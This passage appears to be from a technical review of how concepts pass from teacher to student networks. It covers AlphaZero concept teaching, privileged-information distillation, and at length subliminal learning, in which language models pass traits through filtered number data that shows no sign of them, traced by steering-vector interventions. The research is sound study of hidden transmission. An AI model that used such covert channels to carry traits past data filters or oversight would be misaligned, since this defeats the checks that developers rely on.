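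For each concept, the student was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. They trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set, minimizing KL(teacher ‖ student), and measured agreement on the test set. The teacher's probabilities came from the finished network's policy, without search.

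A weak player might improve from any lessons by a much stronger one, so a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also paired with the teacher's moves. The researchers tested both students on unseen prototypes and on random positions, for four conditions in total. The published curves start from the checkpoint at 16,000 training iterations.

| Student trained on | Tested on unseen prototypes of the concept | Tested on random positions |
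|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of the concept | Improved quickly | Also improved |
| Random positions | Improved much less | Improved much less |

Students trained on prototypes did better on new prototypes than students trained on other positions, which supports teachability (left column). But they also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did (right column), so at least part of what they learned from the prototypes was useful for chess in general.

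Subtracting the advantage on random positions from the advantage on the concept gives a rough estimate of the part specific to the concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on prototypes raises agreement by 30 percentage points on new prototypes and 20 on random positions, while training on random positions raises it by 10 and 5. The prototype-trained student's advantage is then 20 points on the concept and 15 on random positions, which leaves 5 points specific to the concept. The estimate is rough because the student starts below 20% on the prototypes by construction and may have more room to improve on them.

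The concept students also learned quickly. Schut and colleagues compared each student with the later checkpoint in AlphaZero's own training that did equally well on the same concept. The student reached that level after 50 epochs (passes through a small set of prototypes), while self-play took 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations. The preprint gives the self-play range as 10,000 to 100,000 epochs, and one of its appendices gives 5 epochs of teaching instead of 50.

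Neither version supports the claim that teaching is thousands of times faster than self-play. An epoch on a few prototypes and an iteration of self-play involve different amounts of work, and the comparison covers only positions that exemplify one concept, while self-play improves play in every part of the game. The student also received the answers from a network that had already finished its self-play, so the 50 epochs don't include the work of finding those answers.

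According to the paper, choosing the latest checkpoint with less than 20% agreement removed 97.6% of candidate concepts. This criterion depends on the moves a checkpoint chooses before any teaching, so the figure does not mean that students tried and failed to learn those concepts. The main text does not separately report how many concepts students were taught but failed to learn.

A second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they were not novel enough. For each vector, the researchers compared how well they could reconstruct it from directions prominent in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of directions prominent in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. If both percentages apply to the same pool, about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived. Since the researchers selected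 these concepts partly for being teachable, we cannot infer from their success what share of AlphaZero's features a student could learn.

### Four grandmasters

The learner in this test can also be a person. Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase they solved four puzzles per concept, in the second they saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and in the third they solved new ones. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

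| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The players' scores are whole numbers, so with these counts of gains, ties and losses and an average of 0.85, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. At that minimum, the average would still be more than two standard errors from zero, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

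The researchers describe no control group, such as a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles. Without one, the gain might come from a general lesson, such as that the answer will be a quiet or strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players this way, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to priming. They also mention differences in puzzle difficulty, and present the study as a proof of concept.

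One of the concepts shows how hard it is to say what a player has learned. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop later. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero moved its queen to a modest square and prepared a pawn sacrifice directly in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas, but he solved two of four puzzles after the teaching phase, up from none of four before it. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They tried to narrow this down by relating the concept's vector to concepts that people have already named, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

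### What the students' scores establish

The network experiment has better controls than the human one, but both measure moves. The student's score shows that its choices came closer to the teacher's on the kind of position that $v$ selects. It doesn't show that the student has a direction corresponding to $v$, or that such a direction influences its moves. The preprint describes an experiment that amplifies concept vectors inside AlphaZero, which bears on whether the vectors affect the teacher's play. A test of transfer would also need to run that experiment on the student, before and after training.

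Using an earlier checkpoint as the student makes a positive result more likely, because the checkpoint has the same architecture as its teacher and became that teacher through further training. Its early layers may already compute much of what the concept requires. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) used probes to follow human chess concepts through AlphaZero's training and found that many became predictable from the network's activations at around the time its opening knowledge was developing rapidly. Fifty epochs on prototypes may therefore complete a feature that was already forming, or lead the student to use an existing one more often. The results for one checkpoint are also weak evidence about a smaller network or one that learned chess in another way.

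The random positions control for the teacher's greater strength, but not for everything else the prototypes have in common. Each vector selects positions whose preferred lines share some property, which might be a type of pawn structure, a stage of the game or a habit of moving the queen backwards. A student could improve on the test set by learning which moves AlphaZero tends to play in such positions. A random split can also put closely related positions in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

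The preprint's appendices contain two comparisons that address part of this problem. In one, the researchers chose the prototypes with a random vector instead of a concept vector. The journal version states that a random vector would lead to no improvement, which suggests that selection by inequalities alone is not enough to produce a good curriculum. However, a random vector is unlikely to select positions with a recognisable theme, so this control does not separate the concept from a superficial theme that happens to go with it.

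The other comparison, which involves related and unrelated concepts, is close to a mismatched-concept control. In a full version of that control, a student would train on prototypes of concept A and be tested on concept B. If this helped as much as training on prototypes of B, the benefit would come from something that prototypes share in general, such as being difficult positions with a clear best plan. A stricter experiment would match the training positions for opening, material and difficulty, and vary only whether they satisfy the inequalities for $v$. If the student still learned more from the positions that satisfy them, that would be much better evidence that $v$ identifies what the student learned.

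### Learnable by whom, and from what

The experiment shows that a student at 16,000 iterations can learn certain concepts from prototypes and that it learns much less from random positions. It doesn't show that these concepts are learnable in general, because a different student or curriculum might have given a different result. Anyone who claims that a concept is learnable therefore has to state the training conditions.

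Let $s_0$ be the student before training, $D$ the examples that the teacher labels, $L$ the loss and $B$ the training budget, such as the number of epochs. Write $s_D$ for the student that results. Let $E_c$ be a set of unseen examples of concept $c$, and $A$ the agreement with the teacher defined above. The concept is learnable by $s_0$ from $D$, under $L$ and within $B$, if

$$A(s_D, E_c) > A(s_0, E_c) \quad \text{and} \quad A(s_D, E_c) > A(s_{D'}, E_c)$$

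where $D'$ is a comparison set of the same size, used with the same loss and budget. Both differences should be larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The first inequality requires that the student improve, and the second that it improve more than it would from other lessons by the same teacher. The choice of $D'$ therefore determines how much the result means. With random positions as $D'$, a student can pass because prototypes are good training material in general, while prototypes of another concept would make the test harder to pass for that reason.

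Each of the other variables can change whether a student learns a concept. A student with random weights would fail to learn concepts that the 16,000-iteration checkpoint can learn, and that checkpoint learns much less from random positions than from prototypes. A student might need more examples if the only label is the teacher's top move. With enough self-play, AlphaZero learned all of its concepts without a teacher.

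Because of this dependence, one success shows that a student can learn a concept, but a failure rules out only the combination of examples, loss and budget that the researchers tried. To call the concept unlearnable for that student, they would have to rule out every such combination. If the student has the same architecture as its teacher, the architecture can't be what makes a concept unlearnable, because the teacher's own weights would reproduce all of the teacher's behaviour. Training may still fail to reach those weights or equally good ones. A much smaller student may have no weights that reproduce the teacher's behaviour.

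The definition covers only behaviour, the first of the four meanings of transfer. A version for features would replace $A$ with a measure of how well the student's direction corresponds to the teacher's and how changing the student's direction affects the student's outputs.

### Concepts and teaching in learning theory

Computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can infer from examples, uses "concept" in a different sense. There a concept is a labelling rule, which assigns every possible input to "in" or "out", and the learner starts with a class of rules that it considers possible. The teaching dimension, a measure introduced by the computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, counts how many labelled examples a helpful teacher needs. For a rule $c$ in a class $C$, it is the size of the smallest set of examples that only $c$ fits:

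$$\mathrm{TD}(c, C) = \min\{|S| : c \text{ is the only rule in } C \text{ consistent with } S\}$$

The teaching dimension of the whole class is the value for its hardest rule. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and each rule includes every number that is at least $\theta$, where $\theta$ is also a whole number from 1 to 100. To teach $\theta = 37$, a teacher needs two examples, 37 (in) and 36 (out). A learner that chose its own questions by halving the remaining range could need seven, and one that saw random numbers would usually need many more. Well-chosen examples can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as the prototypes did for the chess student.

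The number of examples needed also depends on which other rules the learner considers possible. Suppose the possible rules are "only $n$ is in", for each of the 100 numbers, and "nothing is in". One example teaches "only 37 is in", but teaching "nothing is in" takes all 100, because any number not shown could be the only one in. If the only alternative to "nothing is in" were "everything is in", one example would be enough. Learnability is therefore relative in this theory too, but the theory makes the learner's alternatives explicit.

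Nobody can list all the alternative rules a neural network might learn, because they depend on its architecture, starting weights and training. A finite set of prototypes rarely singles out one rule, so researchers test a trained student on unseen examples instead of proving that it has found the right one. Teaching dimension also ignores how much computation learning takes, since it assumes that the learner discards every rule that does not fit the examples. A student trained by gradient descent may fail to find a good rule even when the examples determine it.

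Learning theory also identifies a concept only by its labels. If two vectors in AlphaZero led to the same choice in every position, they would count as one concept, so the theory gives no way to check which vector a student has learned.

### Teachers with information the student lacks

Better examples and more training can't help if the teacher's answers depend on something the student never sees. This happens when developers deliberately give the teacher extra information, such as the solution to a problem. Lopez-Paz and colleagues call this privileged information and connect its use to distillation. The student has to work without it, so the teacher's advantage may be impossible to pass on.

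Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) analyse this in *PAST* for on-policy self-distillation, in which one language model is both teacher and student. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher, given extra information, produces its own next-token probabilities at each position. In their method the extra information includes the whole finished attempt, so the teacher can see what the student writes next.

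Let $H$ be the text that the student has written so far, $U$ the teacher's extra information, $q_U$ the teacher's probabilities and $\pi$ the student's. Write $\bar q$ for the average of $q_U$ over everything that $U$ could be, given $H$. Feng and colleagues show that the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_U \,\|\, \pi)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_U \,\|\, \bar q)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

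The first part does not depend on the student, so training cannot reduce it. The second is zero when the student matches the teacher's average behaviour given what the student can see. The best possible student therefore learns this average, but not how the teacher's behaviour varies with the hidden information.

They then construct a case in which the student learns nothing from this average. The task is to write $T$ identical binary digits. The student chooses each digit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher looks up the last digit of the student's finished attempt and writes that digit at every position, so it always succeeds.

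At every position, however, the student has seen only its earlier coin flips, which carry no information about the last one. Given what the student has seen, the teacher is on average equally likely to recommend a 0 or a 1. The student already chooses each with equal probability, so exact distillation changes nothing. The loss stays at $\ln 2$, about 0.69 per position, however long training continues. The student's success rate stays at 0.2% for ten digits and approaches zero as the required string gets longer, while the teacher's stays at 100%.

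The failure also depends on who writes the training text. The student learns nothing from the teacher's comments on its own attempts, but it would learn the task if the same teacher wrote complete answers for it to train on. Every text would then be all zeros or all ones, and the student would see the first digit when predicting the second. It would learn to choose a first digit at random and repeat it, which always succeeds.

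Extra information given to the teacher can also help the student when its effects don't cancel out on average. Feng and colleagues measure how much the teacher's choice of the next token raises the chance of success when the student finishes the answer alone. They prove that a teacher averaged over the extra information keeps the average of these gains. A teacher that uses a solution to favour a generally sound first step can pass on that preference, even though the student never sees the solution.

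Their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, suggest that giving the teacher more information helps little unless the teacher is also trained. With a teacher that saw only the reference solution, the student averaged 42.8% on three sets of competition math problems. Showing the teacher the student's complete attempt as well raised this to 43.4%. Training the teacher without showing it the attempt gave 42.9%. Doing both gave 48.4%. In this case, the training rewarded the teacher for turning failed attempts into successes while staying close to what the student might have written. A single run with a larger model gave mixed results across the three sets.

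AlphaZero's students do not face this limit, because they receive the same board position as their teacher. The search that produced the prototypes adds calculation, but its result depends only on the position, apart from any randomness in the search. A student without search may be too small or too briefly trained to reproduce that result, but a larger network or longer training could narrow the gap. Neither would help the student in the binary-digit task, because the missing digit does not exist yet when the student has to choose.

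## Testing whether a student has acquired a causal direction

Schut and colleagues judged what their students had learned by the moves the students chose. Researchers have to measure a student's activations and then change them to find out whether it has acquired a direction. Several groups have done this for subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait.

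### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. In their main experiment, a language model instructed to love owls continued sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the results, came to prefer owls too. Before fine-tuning, the researchers discarded every output that broke the required format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this removed 23–38% of the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

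Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats and a stricter filter. A second language model flagged any sequence with a conceivable link to cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or 99 97 116, the character codes that spell "cat". They then asked the students 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." The students of Qwen 2.5-7B answered "cat" 67.7% of the time, against 2.0% for the reference model. The 67.7% is an average over six training runs that varied considerably (95% confidence interval 49% to 86%).

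Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for how a student can learn to favour cats from a teacher's numbers. In their account, the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector that makes the model favour cats when the subject is animals and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the change in the numbers. A student can reproduce that change by learning to add a similar vector to its own activations, which makes it favour cats too. If this is right, the teacher's vector should appear in the student, and adding or removing it should change the student's preference.

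### Comparing the two vectors

The teacher's and the student's vectors are differences of means over a set of number prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{mean}_x\left[h_{\text{ref}}(\text{trait},\, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(\text{neutral},\, x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{mean}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral},\, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(\text{neutral},\, x)\right]$$

Here "trait" and "neutral" stand for the two system prompts, and "ref" for the reference model. The student never receives the trait prompt in training or testing. Neither calculation involves a question about animals, so a later effect on the student's favourite animal doesn't simply follow from how the vector was found.

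Blank and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the teacher's vector and the student's shift at intervals over the first 1,000 training steps, averaging over all layers. The similarity rose steadily for every trait they tried. As a control, they trained a student on numbers that the model had written under the neutral prompt, and the similarity between this student's shift and the teachers' vectors stayed near 0.1. Fine-tuning on number sequences therefore produces the alignment only if the numbers come from a teacher with the trait.

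The vectors for different traits might still be similar because they all come from the same kind of prompt. The researchers therefore subtracted the average vector across traits from each vector and compared what was left. A student's vector remained close to its own teacher's, while its cosine similarity with other teachers' vectors was typically near zero.

### Four interventions

A high cosine similarity shows that the student's activations moved in the teacher's direction, but not that this movement causes the preference for cats. Blank and colleagues tested whether it does with four interventions, two on the finished models and two on the process that generated the teacher's data.

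| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student's vector to the reference model | The reference model names cats far more often, though less often than the student |
| Replace the student's component along its vector with the reference model's | Over half of the preference disappears |
| Remove the teacher's vector while the instructed teacher writes numbers | New students acquire almost none of the preference |
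| Add the teacher's vector to the reference model, without the instruction, while it writes numbers | New students name cats far more often than the reference model does |

The first intervention is a test of sufficiency. It changes nothing in the reference model except by adding the vector, so the vector alone can produce much of the behaviour. The second is a test of necessity. If $h_S$ and $h_R$ are the activations of the student and the reference model on the same text, and $\hat v$ is the student's vector scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

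$$h' = h_S + \left((h_R - h_S)\cdot \hat v\right)\hat v$$

If the student's activation has a component of 5 along $\hat v$ and the reference model's has a component of 1, the intervention sets the student's component to 1 and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged. This removes much of the preference, so the student depends on the direction in its ordinary operation. The remaining preference must come from other changes that fine-tuning made.

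The last two interventions test how the trait enters the data. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector but kept the instruction to love cats, the numbers no longer passed on the preference, so the vector is necessary for the numbers to carry the trait. The fourth intervention shows that the vector is also sufficient. These two results are the strongest evidence that the direction itself passes from teacher to student, because the researchers changed only the teacher and found the effect in the student.

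The same pattern held for code, paraphrases of ordinary text, and a teacher that had learned its preference through fine-tuning. Transfer from the fine-tuned teacher was weaker, and its students named cats 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data. Steering the reference model with the student's vector reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

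The method links the two vectors less directly than it appears to. The researchers removed the student's own vector from the student, rather than the teacher's, so the connection between this test and the teacher depends on the cosine between the two vectors. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each experiment. For Qwen, the steering tests used a teacher's vector from layer 23 at three times its natural length and a student's vector from layer 10 at 0.6 times its length, whereas the cosine is an average over all layers. Choosing these settings separately makes a positive result easier to obtain, although the filtered data and the questions about animals stayed the same throughout.

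The vector also leaves much of the teacher's behaviour unexplained. Blank and colleagues measured how well the reference model predicted the teacher's numbers. Its average loss per token was 0.727. Including the instruction to love cats in the model's context reduced this loss by 0.141, while adding the teacher's vector at the start of the answer reduced it by only 0.045, about a third as much. The rest of the effect may lie in other directions, at other positions in the text, or in effects that vary from prompt to prompt.

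A constant shift can account for much of what happens in the language models, but not for what happens in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues trained such a classifier with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. A student trained to match only those three outputs recognised over half of the test digits. When Blank and colleagues let such a student adjust only its biases, which add the same constants whatever the input, its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

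### Directions that a student acquires but does not express

If students learn whatever vector steers their teacher, they should also learn vectors that have no meaning. Blank and colleagues steered a model with random vectors while it wrote numbers, then trained students on those numbers. The students acquired the random vectors. Within 1,000 steps, the cosine between a student's shift and the steering vector was above 0.5 in every case. The students also became better than the reference model at predicting text the steered teacher had written. They showed no recognisable trait, because a random vector doesn't represent one.

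A student can acquire a vector internally without expressing it in its behaviour. Vectors for pirate speech, Shakespearean style and cheerfulness passed into the students and changed how they wrote. The vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang also passed into the students, but the students did not adopt either style. Steering the teacher with either of these two vectors had produced the intended style less than 20% of the time.

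The same idea predicts which preferences a student will show. For each of the 16 animals, the researchers measured how often steering with its vector made Qwen name the animal as its favourite, and how often a student named it after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred it. The correlation between the two rates was 0.752, and no student acquired a preference for any of the four animals for which steering never worked. With only 16 animals, other explanations are possible. For example, an animal that the model already mentions often might be easier both to steer towards and to teach.

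Peacocks were an exception. Steering toward them worked well, but students showed no preference for them after two passes through the data. After ten passes, students named peacocks about as often as the steered model did. A student that doesn't express a trait may not have trained for long enough.

The signal can also be present in the data without reaching the student at all. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the teacher's instruction from its numbers. They kept the reference model's weights fixed and looked for the system prompt $s$ under which it would best predict the data. If the teacher's actual prompt was $s^*$, the expected loss is

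$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\right]$$

This is lowest when $s = s^*$, so with enough data one can identify the instruction from the numbers. Searching all possible prompts is impractical, so Hu and colleagues trained a sequence of vectors to stand in for the prompt, asked the model to put those vectors into words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. With the recovered prompts, the model chose that animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original instructions.

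Their method also recovered the trait from numbers that had not changed a student's preferences. When they changed how they trained the student, for instance by adjusting only the vectors that represent its input tokens, some of the models that had not shown the teacher's preference began to show it. So if a student does not take on a trait, we cannot conclude that the teacher's outputs lacked it.

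### Which trait did the student learn?

A researcher who asks only about cats cannot tell whether the student has learned to like cats in particular or something broader, such as pets. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, therefore measured every combination in a set of 30 traits. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they recorded

$$SL(z, z') = \text{mean}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

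where $q$ runs over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" An increase of 1 in this measure multiplies the probability of the answer by about 2.7. The traits were colours, animals, cities or trees, and the researchers tested five open models with several kinds of training data, which gave 900 pairings of a teacher and an experimental condition.

In 678 cases (75.3%), another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of those, that answer belonged to the same group as the trait, such as another shade of red. For example, training on numbers from a teacher that preferred vermilion raised the natural log-probability of "red" by 10.89 compared with a control student and that of "scarlet" by 6.21, but that of "vermilion" by only 0.16. This made "red" more than 50,000 times as probable as in the control, and "vermilion" about 1.2 times as probable. Testing only for "vermilion"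 would have shown almost no transfer.

A trait's probability can grow by a large multiple and still be small if it started out tiny. Zhao and Zhong report that when they compared final probabilities, other answers still tended to be more likely than the teacher's trait. Early in training, the students' probabilities changed in much the same way whichever colour the teacher loved. Before training, Qwen gave "blue" 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colours, and after 43 steps "blue" had become less likely for the students of 29 of the 30 teachers. Differences between the students emerged later, so a brief training run can change a student's preferences in a way that has little to do with its particular teacher.

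These results don't necessarily count against the transfer of a direction, since the direction may be broader than its label. Zhao and Zhong took the vector that each teacher's instruction produced and added it to the reference model while the model answered the questions. The answers this made more likely tended to be the ones that gained most in the student, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81 in twelve settings. So perhaps the student learned the vermilion teacher's vector quite accurately, and the vector mainly promotes "red". Zhao and Zhong call this evidence correlational because they did not remove the vectors to see whether the pattern of transfer changed.

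Their experiments with pairs of colours support the same conclusion. They gave each teacher two colours whose vectors pointed in similar or opposed directions. One colour ended above the control student's level and the other below it in 22% of the similar pairs and 58% of the opposed pairs. We would expect this difference if the student learns roughly the sum of the two vectors, because opposed vectors partly cancel.

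### Ten students in a row

Models increasingly train on text from other models, which may themselves have been trained this way. Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait persists through a chain of students. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B to prefer owls and trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned model generated. They then trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and continued for ten generations. They built three chains and asked every model the same 20 questions.

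The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of their answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untreated model never did in 300 answers. The researchers also measured how far each student's activations had moved from the untreated model's along an owl direction. For each chain, they built this direction from the teachers of the other two chains, so that no chain was judged by its own teacher. At layer 24, the tenth students had moved about 58% as far as the original teachers, so the internal change faded more slowly than the behaviour.

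When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, yet their activations were still shifted along the owl direction on all 20 questions. The shift was 26–29% as large as their teachers', which may have been too small to affect an answer. It was essentially zero in two control chains, one that began with an untreated model and one whose teacher had passed on almost no usable data.

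To check whether the remaining direction could still cause the behaviour, the researchers measured each tenth student's average shift under the default prompt and added it to the original model. With no system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, though the students mentioned none. The same procedure with the two control chains produced no mentions of owls.

This result required strong steering. The added vector was 93% as long as a typical activation at that layer. At half that strength, with the default prompt, the owl rate was between 0 and 5%. The experiment shows what the direction can do under strong steering, but it doesn't establish that the owl answers students give without steering depend on it. The chains were also not a random sample. Teachers that differed only in random seed produced between 1.5% and 96.5% usable sequences, and the researchers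 chose two of the three chains because their rates were high.

Their other measurements show why a shift along a direction is not enough to establish that the direction is causal. They built a decoy by subtracting one "dolphin" direction from another, so that no concept should remain. The students' activations had moved about as far along the decoy as along a direction that contrasted owls with dolphins, but adding the decoy to the original model produced owls in at most 1.3% of answers. The students' activations had also shifted along the teachers' direction at all 28 layers, but steering with it produced owls only at layers 21 to 28.

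### Interventions that mislead

Steering can mislead too, because a model may respond to a change that never occurs in its normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one run of a model into another. To patch along a direction $\hat v$, they change the activation $h_B$ on one input to match the activation $h_A$ on another:

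$$h' = h_B + \left((h_A - h_B)\cdot\hat v\right)\hat v$$

This is the same operation as Blank and colleagues' replacement test, except that the second activation comes from another input instead of another model.

Their example is a network with three hidden units. An input $x$ gives the activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network outputs $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activations from the input 5.

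| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units together, (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference between the two activations, (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Only the third row of the table is misleading. The first unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and patching along a direction that includes the second unit carries this difference into the second unit. The output changes exactly as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores $x$, but the change passes through the second unit, which is inactive on every real input.

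Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give someone a bottle of milk, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction in one layer to carry information about the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

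A residual-stream direction trained in the same way kept far more of its effect. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a comparable removal. A figure above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every layer adds its output to the stream, so no earlier signal can bypass the patch.

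In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions. They applied the removal test to the third unit in the small network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Part of that direction also has no effect on the output, because it lies along a combination of the second and third units whose contributions cancel. When they removed this part, only 20% of the effect remained, and the patched network output 1.8 instead of 5. The test can therefore reject a genuine direction. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching along the disputed direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases.

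Both sides accept that a patch can change the output through directions that the network does not use on ordinary inputs. They disagree about whether such an effect reveals something about the network's structure or misleads the researcher. A researcher studying what a student learned has more reason to worry, because the claim is that the student uses the direction, and an effect through an unused pathway would not support that claim.

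Training a direction to have a large effect makes the problem worse. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for small changes, the effects of patching separate perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole:

$$\text{effect(part)} + \text{effect(rest)} \approx \text{effect(whole)}$$

Patching part of an activation can therefore have a larger effect than patching all of it only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In one small Qwen model that judged film reviews, patching a trained direction had three times the effect of patching the whole final activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of the whole activation instead of to produce the largest effect possible. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole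 activation beside that of any trained direction. By this standard, even the effect of Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction looks somewhat inflated, because patching the direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the entire residual stream.

The vectors in the subliminal learning experiments are safer in this respect because they are differences between averages and were not trained to have an effect. Such a difference has no component along a direction in which the two averages agree, so the silent second unit stays at zero in the last row of the table. The vectors are less safe when researchers multiply them, add them at layers other than the one they came from, or use them on questions unlike the prompts that produced them, all of which happened in some of these experiments. Replacing a student's component with the reference model's is less risky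 than strong steering, since both values occur naturally on the same text. Researchers could check the result by also copying the reference model's whole activation into the student at the same layer. If that removed less of the preference than replacing one component did, the single-component result would be suspect.

### Directions that were there before

The reference model already had the directions for owls and cats, and its later layers responded to them. The students learned to activate these directions in situations where the reference model would not.

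An entirely new feature might fail the first of Blank and colleagues' interventions, as Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction did when they added it to the base model. To test such a feature, researchers would have to steer the student itself, or a separately trained student, and use other methods to show that the reference model has no equivalent.

The random vectors are the closest to something new that the students acquired, since the reference model presumably had no use for them. But the students learned a nearly constant shift, present whatever the text was about. A feature such as "this text is French" has to be active on some texts and inactive on others, so the student must learn to compute when it applies. An average over number prompts would not show whether a student had learned this. To test for such a feature, researchers would need to compare teacher and student input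 by input, check that the student's direction becomes active on the right new examples, and show that removing it changes the student's behaviour on those examples but not on others.

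## Why a direction passes between some models and not others

In most subliminal learning experiments, the teacher and the student are copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappears when the two are different models. They also proved a theorem that partly explains this for a student that takes a single step of gradient descent.

### One gradient step from a shared start

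Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and let $f(\theta)$ list all the outputs that the student will learn to match. The teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + D$, where $D$ is a small change. To first order, this changes the outputs by

$$f(\theta_0 + D) - f(\theta_0) \approx JD$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. Suppose the student minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. Its gradient at $\theta_0$ is then $-J^\top J D$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by

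$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J D$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$D \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\, \|JD\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs, and never in the opposite direction. The KL loss weights the output differences, but the student still never moves the opposite way.

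If the teacher's change came from one gradient step on another loss, such as one that falls as the model names owls more often, then moving along $D$ lowers that loss to first order. The student's step, also to first order, cannot raise that loss and usually lowers it, even if the training inputs are unrelated to owls.

A model with three weights shows what the result leaves open. Its only visible output is the sum of the first two weights, so $J = (1, 1, 0)$. The learning rate is 0.1.

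| Teacher's change $D$ | Change in output $JD$ | Student's step | Inner product with $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | (0.3, 0.3, 0) | 0.9 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

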